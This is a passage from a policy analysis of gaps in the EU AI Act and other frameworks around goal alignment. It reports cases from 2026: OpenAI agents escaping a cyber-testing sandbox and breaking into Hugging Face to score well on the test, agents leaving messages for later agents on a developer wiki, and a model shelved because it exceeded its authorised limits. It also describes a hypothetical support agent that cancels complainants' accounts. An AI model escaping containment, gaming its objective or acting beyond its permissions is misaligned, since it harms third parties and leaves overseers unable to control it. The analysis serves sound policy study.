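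Goal alignment is missing here too. ChatGPT had been out for two months, and OpenAI had publicly presented the training method behind it as a way of aligning models with what users want, so inexperience is a weaker excuse for the omission in 2023 than in 2019.

NIST's framework is easier to defend because it includes validity. It uses the standard engineering definition of validation, which is producing objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Like the IEEE's principle of "fitness for purpose", this is closer to goal alignment than anything in the Guidelines' seven requirements. But it works less well for a frontier model, which has no specific intended use to validate against, and the framework is voluntary.

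The framework also contains one of the clearest traces of the 2019 texts outside Europe. NIST defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of objectives", and names the OECD's 2019 Recommendation as a source for the wording. The OECD replaced its own definition ten months later. The borrowing shows that an agency can copy an assumption about goals from another official text without anyone examining it. It doesn't show that NIST took its list of characteristics from the OECD, since a definition is much easier to copy than a list that an agency has put through its own consultations.

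### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. In *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), the AI policy non-profit The Future Society found that lawmakers had not designed the Act with agents in mind, but that it still covers them, largely through the duties it attaches to the models they run on.

Suppose the broadband company replaces its phone agent with one built on a frontier model, gives it access to customers' accounts, and tells it to close as many complaints as possible. The agent might do so by cancelling the accounts of people who complain. The model's developer has tested how the model behaves in general, but not with these instructions and permissions. The broadband company knows both, but customer support is still not a high-risk use. Neither company has to test the model with that combination of instructions and permissions.

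Developers who follow the Code of Practice must still consider which tools a model may be given, and must keep monitoring it after release. Supervision also improves when one company makes both the model and the agent. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, while national authorities enforce the rules for most others. A single regulator can therefore look at the model and the agent together if OpenAI sells the finished agent, but responsibility is split if the broadband company builds it.

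A case from 2026 suggests that the duty to report incidents can cover the actions of AI agents. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as their own notice board, leaving results and hints for later agents. Four security specialists counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but declined to say when the report had arrived.

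The duty worked less clearly in another case, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. This matters for alignment because an agent's unwanted behavior can be useful early evidence of a bad objective even when it causes little damage, and a duty that depends on serious harm will miss much of that evidence. Uuk reports that in November the forum that advises the Commission on the Act was still discussing agents as one possible subject for its work.

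### Models that are not on the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it markets them. Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, points out that the Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these provisions make the duties on documentation, testing and incident reports depend on a sale or release.

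The exemption has a sensible purpose. Researchers train many models only to test an idea, and most never become products. If every experiment needed a full set of documents, small laboratories would run fewer of them, with no benefit to anyone. Product law can generally ignore prototypes because a pacemaker on a workbench can't hurt a patient. But a capable model can do harm while still in the laboratory if it gets onto the internet.

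Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described the wider problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It warned that companies could use their most capable systems internally, including to speed up their own AI research, while outsiders knew little about it. The lead author, Charlotte Stix, had previously coordinated the expert group.

The concern is related to the one alignment problem that the expert group described. Footnote 20 of the December 2018 draft was about a machine that designs its own successor, and a company would do that work in-house before it sold anything. Of everything the group cut, this footnote is the most relevant to the gap for unreleased models. But it was only a warning, and there is no reason to think that keeping it would have led the Commission to abandon product law.

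Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, rejects the idea that the Act is too narrow and says its rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She is right about models being prepared for the market, because a developer has to assess the risks before release. Her claim is harder to defend for a model that its developer never intends to sell.

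American states have tried other triggers. Huxiu reports that California counts the computing power used in retraining towards its threshold, and that Illinois lists development among the activities its law covers. The main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model. The states regulate earlier stages indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. Lawmakers can therefore narrow this gap without settling what goal alignment means.

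### The break-in at Hugging Face

The gap stopped being theoretical in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their cyber capabilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them do well on the test. OpenAI admitted its models' role on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

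This was specification gaming with real victims. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could find weaknesses in software, and the models pursued a good result by means that nobody had authorised. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the event to a "malfunction during testing", but the models worked very well towards the wrong goal, unlike a program that crashes. A computer wrote the entry's text, and it isn't the OECD's official view, but "malfunction" is the label one would expect from a vocabulary with a heading for robustness and none for goals.

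Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the event probably fell outside the duty to report, since Article 55 binds providers of models on the market and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. But according to OpenAI's report, the unreleased model did most of the work (summarised in Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

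A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The testing exemption gives this reading some support, because it doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions. A test that spills onto another company's servers is arguably a real-world test, although that exclusion was presumably written for tests that a company deliberately runs in the real world.

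The official's reading may be enough to require a report after an escape, but it is much less useful for preventing one. The duties to assess risks and protect a model are supposed to keep it contained, but under this reading the company learns only after containment has failed that those duties applied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. If OpenAI had been testing only the unreleased model, one of the better arguments for a duty to report would not have applied.

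Companies, not regulators, made the decisive discoveries. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI then identified its own models as the cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a model had entered another organisation's systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* suggests that the OpenAI case prompted this review. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they went public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but the Commission could not yet enforce the rules because its powers only began on 2 August.

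An earlier report to an outside body might have made a difference. OpenAI knew in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, that models under test were reaching the internet, and it later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. If it had been required to report any escape from a test environment within a few days, people with no stake in finishing the evaluation would have been involved. They might not have stopped the evaluation, but OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why it was safe to continue.

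It is less clear that a general alignment requirement would have helped. The process duty, for example, would have required OpenAI to test whether its models could score well while defeating the purpose of a task. But OpenAI was already testing its models, and the damage happened during the test. More testing without better containment could have increased the danger. The useful part of the duty would have been the requirement to report failures found before release, provided the report went to someone outside the company.

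### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits people had set on what it was allowed to do. This is a plain failure of goal alignment, and the company treated it as a reason not to sell a flagship product.

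OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful. If it had released the model in Europe, Article 55 would have required it to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, forbids a company to proceed if it finds those risks unacceptable. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself. It had just been through a public scandal, which gave it commercial reasons to be careful too, so outsiders can't tell how much the law contributed. This check was at least partly voluntary, and another company could have judged the same results acceptable.

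cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But a company that follows this advice may also take the model out of the area the Act covers most clearly. A developer that shelves a release doesn't have to stop using the model internally, and the Act's duties are least certain for the models that a developer considers too risky to sell.

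The United States had already shown that a government can delay a release without a law on alignment. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request before launching it in July, as DW reported. But a review before launch doesn't control what happens in a company's own tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face the month it launched.

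### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A further regulation, dated 10 August, covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a case that may end in a fine proceeds (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

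The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries. Some news reports merged the two sets, which made the safety inquiry look broader than it was.

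According to Euronews, as cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin notes that her own outlet had not verified this independently. Virkkunen has confirmed a further round of requests. The Commission asked the two companies on 6 November (the date given in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*) how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

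Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these gave no overall picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She suspected that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also covers the conversation, in which she described investigations as a possible later step. Headlines in October had already announced an investigation, but Hardwareluxx noted at the time that the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a sanction.

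Most of the questions the Commission has made public concern containment, monitoring and outside testing. None directly addresses what the models learned to pursue in training, or why breaking into another company became a way of pursuing it. This may reflect the older vocabulary of security and oversight, but a more ordinary explanation is that a regulator's first concern after a break-in is preventing the next one. Providers of models with systemic risk also received extra questions on Article 55, which may well cover the models' tendencies.

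The regulator's advisers have been more willing to discuss the subject that the expert group pushed into a footnote because so many members thought it unrealistic. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. He co-wrote the January 2019 article that called the split between near- and long-term concerns a mistake.

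A separate problem is that the AI Office has a small team to check the claims of several very large companies. Before its powers took effect, it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, made the same complaint. They want the EU to verify what developers declare about their computing power and test results, since the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

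Outsiders can give only limited help. The Commission's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Firms that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, and employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower channel. The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for unreleased models, because only people inside a company know how those models behave. A wiki operator whose site fills up with messages from agents has no equivalent way to complain about the model.

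On 1 December, EU ministers went beyond the Act and called for a global agreement on AI safety. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report, says Hungary had earlier proposed placing external evaluators inside laboratories that develop advanced models. These evaluators would be present before a model went on sale, so they would address the gap that Hugging Face exposed more directly than any change to a list of trustworthy properties would.

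### Where each gap comes from

A gap can be blamed on the 2019 omission only if it concerns systems with the wrong goals and an additional requirement in the Guidelines would have had a realistic chance of closing it. In the table below, evidence is strong when the text of a law, the dates or published research largely settle the cause, moderate when the texts show a link but other explanations remain plausible, and weak when the cause is mostly a guess.

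The gap for models in training or in-house use has two causes. The rules for general-purpose models apply only once a model is placed on the market, a condition that comes from product law, and there is an exemption for research. That exemption wasn't in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the later negotiations are partly responsible for the gap.

| Gap | Most likely cause | Strength of the evidence | Could an eighth requirement in 2019 have closed it? |
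|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of high-risk systems need no independent check on the objective | The 2019 omission, along with later choices by lawmakers | Moderate: drafters reused the list and took goals as given, but passed up several chances to add a check | Possibly |
| High-risk duties start only in 2027 and 2028 | Political bargaining, helped by late standards | Strong | No |
| The Commission requested no European standard on goals | The 2019 omission, indirectly, because the request follows the Act's articles | Weak | Possibly |
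| NIST's list has no heading for goals | The 2019 omission, through the OECD's definition | Moderate for the definition, weak for the list | Possibly |
| Nobody has to test agents in everyday uses such as customer support | Product-law structure, which ties duties to the intended purpose | Strong | No |
| Duties are uncertain for models in training or in-house use | Product-law structure, reinforced by political bargaining over the research exemption | Strong | No |
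| Companies don't know exactly how serious an incident must be before they report it | Political bargaining over a text that left the threshold vague | Weak | No |
| No developer can prove that a model will stay within its authorised scope | Technical limits | Strong | No |
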